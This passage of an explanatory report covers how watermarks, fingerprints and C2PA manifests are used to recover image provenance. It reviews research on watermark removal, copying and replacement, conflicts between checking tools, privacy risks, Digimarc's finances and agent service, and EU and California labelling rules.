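The researchers counted a watermark as detected if more than 75% of its bits were correct, so every watermark passed. Recovering a manifest is harder than detecting a watermark, because a lookup needs the exact identifier. Error correction would have to repair as many as 25 wrong bits, and the researchers did not test whether it could.

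Adobe's figures for TrustMark show that this margin can be small. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, report that a detector read 96% of TrustMark's bits correctly on average after simulated everyday changes. With 28 check bits, TrustMark can repair up to four wrong bits in 100, so the average image is right at the limit. Accuracy also varied a good deal between images, so some would probably fail.

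People can also remove watermarks deliberately. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), cites research in which people removed watermarks almost completely with little visible damage. It concludes that sophisticated attackers can still remove even the most robust invisible watermarks. It also cites evidence that AI image editing can destroy watermarks designed to survive ordinary changes, so someone who retouches a photo with an AI tool might erase its watermark by accident.

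In case a watermark is removed, Adobe also keeps a fingerprint, which adds nothing to the picture that anyone could remove. But Collomosse and Parsons point out that a browser relying on fingerprints alone would have to search for every picture without metadata. This would be hard at scale and would reveal what the reader was looking at. A browser can use watermarks to identify which pictures are worth looking up, but only while the watermarks survive.

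### Copied and replaced watermarks

Someone can also copy a watermark from a genuine picture to a fake one, so that the fake leads to a genuine manifest from, for example, a news agency. The manifest's signature will be valid. The hard binding will fail, but this doesn't show that the picture is fake, because legitimate compressed copies fail the same test.

As a remedy, Collomosse and Parsons propose comparing fingerprints. Before signing, the creator's software computes a fingerprint of the picture and stores it in the manifest. The reader's software recovers the manifest, computes a fingerprint of the picture on the screen and compares it with the stored one. If the watermark came from a different picture, the fingerprints should differ. An attacker can't change the stored fingerprint without invalidating the manifest's signature.

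This check works best when the two pictures look very different. A forger might instead copy the watermark onto a version of the same photo with one face or word changed. Adobe trained its fingerprint to ignore resizing and compression but to react to edits that change a picture's meaning, and it uses a second AI model to compare likely matches. Even so, C2PA describes fingerprint matching as "probabilistic rather than exact", and its guidance on recovery makes the check optional.

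An attacker can also replace a watermark, and the fingerprint check doesn't catch this. The attacker makes the old watermark unreadable, adds a new one and registers a new manifest under it. That manifest can contain a correct fingerprint of the picture, so the check passes. A fingerprint search might still find the original manifest if the reader's software searches a repository that has it.

In C2PA's example of this attack, the victim is a journalist called Alice, and a listener becomes suspicious because someone else signed the manifest for her recording. The example assumes the listener already knows the recording is Alice's. A stranger's name on a manifest shows who controls the signing key, but not whether that person made the recording. The name may also belong to a camera or software company rather than a person.

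The name can even be wrong if someone has misused a key. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

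### How much a recovered manifest proves

Microsoft and Adobe differ on how far readers should rely on recovery. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a manifest, watermark and fingerprint check could produce for one file. Only 20 gave high confidence, and these came down to two situations:

- The file has a valid manifest with a matching hash.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

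The second situation can arise when someone deletes the manifest but leaves the rest of the file unchanged. If a social network has also shrunk or recompressed the picture, the hash won't match, and Young and colleagues class the result as low confidence. They recommend that developers of public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies make weaker evidence available to forensic investigators.

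This is awkward for Digimarc and C2PA, because recovering credentials from compressed pictures on social media is one of their main reasons for using watermarks. Under Microsoft's advice, an ordinary reader might never see the recovered manifest. A matching fingerprint would not change that, because Young and colleagues do not think fingerprints are a viable way to reach high confidence. Adobe's approach, by contrast, is to show the recovered credentials once the fingerprint check has passed.

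Microsoft's caution makes sense for a label that people will read as proof, but it seems too strict for a reader who only wants to know where a picture might have come from, as long as the tool makes clear that the match is uncertain and shows the original thumbnail.

### When the watermark and the manifest disagree

An image can have a valid manifest and a watermark that contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues produced this contradiction by giving watermarked AI-generated images a manifest that mentioned only human editing, and the manifest and the watermark each passed their own check.

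The researchers also submitted one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site from the Content Authenticity Initiative. The site showed the image as AI-generated when it carried an honest manifest and as edited by a person when it carried the misleading one. It did not check the watermark in either case, and its only warning was that it did not recognise the issuer of the researchers' test certificate.

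Software that compared each image's watermark with its manifest correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including 2,000 in which the two contradicted each other. The researchers chose the watermark, had its detector and knew what the manifests could contain, which made a perfect score easier to achieve. Still, the result shows that the comparison itself is simple. It would fail if the watermark were too damaged to read, because the false manifest would then be the only evidence.

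The watermark in this study marked an image as AI-generated but did not lead to a stored manifest, which would have given the reader more information. Young and colleagues describe a case where someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photo, and the tool then watermarks the photo. A checker that reads only the watermark might label the whole photo as AI-generated. If the checker also recovers the manifest, it can show a thumbnail of the original and the small area that changed.

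### Repositories, detectors and old signatures

If a repository closes, its watermarks remain in the pictures but no longer lead to manifests. Young and colleagues say more research is needed on how to run these repositories, including whether to combine them into one. Collomosse and Parsons suggest keeping the shared directory of repositories on a ledger similar to a blockchain, but somebody would still have to pay to keep the manifests online.

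Keeping a watermark detector private may make attacks harder, but it also means fewer programs can find the watermark. Attackers can use a public detector to check their work, so Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company releases one. Collomosse and Parsons argue that readers need public detectors anyway, so secret technology has little advantage over open-source watermarks. Their argument counts against the claim by Digimarc's former chief executive, Riley McCormack, that a trustworthy watermark can't use open-source technology.

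A lookup can succeed and still return a manifest that software rejects. Golaszewski and colleagues describe their analysis as the first comprehensive independent study of C2PA's security. It mostly concerns signatures and the software that checks them, but several of its findings are relevant to watermark recovery because a recovered manifest has to pass the same checks.

An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A "durable" credential can therefore be easy to find and still fail validation.

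An attacker can replace a manifest's trusted timestamp without the checking software noticing. This makes comparing dates a less reliable way to detect a swapped manifest. A copy of the manifest in an independent repository is probably safer than the one in the file, because the attacker can't easily alter the repository copy.

**Inconsistent results:** Different approved checkers can disagree about the same file. Two readers might recover the same manifest and reach opposite conclusions.

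C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, as did Google in its Pixel 10 Pro phone. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a reply.

### What a watermark adds to the privacy risk

In July 2026 the human rights group WITNESS launched a report on how governments and others could use Content Credentials for surveillance. WITNESS supports provenance technology but wants stronger safeguards. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario from the report in which a filmmaker sends a clip anonymously to a press freedom group. Her editing software has added her account details to the manifest by default, so the file she sends includes her name.

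A watermark could make that mistake harder to undo. The press freedom group could protect her by deleting the metadata before publishing the clip, but if the clip is watermarked, anyone who finds it might still be able to recover a stored manifest containing her name. C2PA (2024) recognises a version of this risk in its assessment of possible harms, which recommends that a person check each match. C2PA also advises software makers to let creators delete stored manifests. Software makers don't have to follow either recommendation, so the filmmaker's protection depends on which software she uses.

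Checking a file can also put the reader's privacy at risk. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compared WITNESS's work with the security analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues. She reports that public checking sites receive the whole file, the user's IP address and the time of the check. Some software that checks files on the user's own device still contacted a server every minute.

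Watermark lookups could add to these records. Even when a browser sends only the identifier, the repository's operator learns which picture the reader is checking. If a browser looked up every watermark automatically, the operator could build a partial history of what the reader had viewed.

WITNESS also worries that someone could collect many manifests and build a profile of a photographer's movements. McCollum notes that signatures can stop validating within a year, which could limit how far back a reliable profile goes. This protection is weak because a person can still read the location and date in an expired manifest.

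### Who uses watermark recovery

C2PA had approved 54 products from 31 companies under its conformance programme by 14 May 2026, but approval doesn't show that a product can recover credentials through a watermark. C2PA names LinkedIn and YouTube as platforms that display credentials, though displaying an attached manifest is much simpler than recovering one that is missing.

It is unclear whether any major social network or browser looks up watermarks by default. The clearest examples of tools that do are the Digimarc and Adobe browser extensions, which people have to install themselves. C2PA's July 2026 guidance sends readers to Content Credentials Verify, the site that ignored the watermark in Nemecek and colleagues' test.

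Platforms have a financial reason to keep deleting manifests. The blogger Sean Goedecke estimates that C2PA data adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which becomes expensive for a large social network. A watermark avoids most of this storage cost, but it only helps if the reader's software checks for it.

Digimarc does not appear to have disclosed how many customers use its C2PA service or how much revenue the service brings in. In October 2025, McCormack began the company's quarterly call by discussing gift cards and product authentication, according to a MarketBeat transcript (2025). By August 2026, Paul Carreiro had replaced him as chief executive.

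Digimarc's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, was $11.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, down 27% from a year earlier, according to Webull's *Digimarc (DMRC) Stock Rallies Even As ARR Erosion Deepens Losses*. The company had $8.8 million in cash and securities at the end of June, down from $12.9 million six months before (Digimarc, 2026). It used only $1.0 million of cash in the second quarter, so these figures don't suggest that it is about to close. But they matter to a publisher that expects Digimarc to keep the publisher's manifests online for decades.

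#### Digimarc's product for AI agents

The service that Digimarc launched in May 2026 relies on C2PA more than on watermarks. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI systems to call outside tools, to let an agent request a signed C2PA manifest for a file it has produced. Digimarc's software checks the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the time of the request before issuing the manifest. Other tools let the customer verify, log and retrieve these records.

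C2PA supplies the format of the signed record, and Digimarc adds the rules for which agents can get one. The watermark is optional, which is sensible because a company can often preserve manifests within its own systems and needs a watermark mainly when files leave them. Digimarc announced the service with "a select group of early build partners", which it did not name, so the launch is not evidence of wide use.

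#### AI developers' own watermarks

Adobe has used fingerprints as well as watermarks to connect its AI images to stored credentials. In 2024, Collomosse and Parsons wrote that Adobe was fingerprinting many millions of images a day from Firefly, its image generator, so that it could recover their Content Credentials. Microsoft's report recommends that AI companies link a watermark to a manifest where possible.

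Elsewhere, the two technologies often seem to run separately. Nemecek and colleagues knew of no working system that compared a manifest with a watermark, and they say that detectors for watermarks such as Google's SynthID have no access to the manifest. They also cite an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. A generator with both may still not connect them, because a watermark that means only "made with AI" has no identifier to look up.

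### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output, as far as technically feasible, in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as AI-generated. Young and colleagues write that the requirement takes effect in August 2026 and carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. Techdirt reports that the rules led Anthropic to watermark AI-generated text.

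California's AI Transparency Act is more detailed. According to Young and colleagues, from August 2026 it requires AI providers to include a hidden disclosure in their output that gives the provider's name, the system's version and the creation date. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer a public detection tool.

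From January 2027, large online platforms in California will have to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where feasible and let users inspect it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must give users the option to add provenance data.

As Young and colleagues describe them, neither law requires a watermark to lead to a manifest. A provider in California could choose to use such a watermark and keep the required details in the manifest. The platform rule could also reduce the need for recovery by keeping more manifests attached to their files. It is less clear whether a platform would have to look up a watermark when the manifest is gone.
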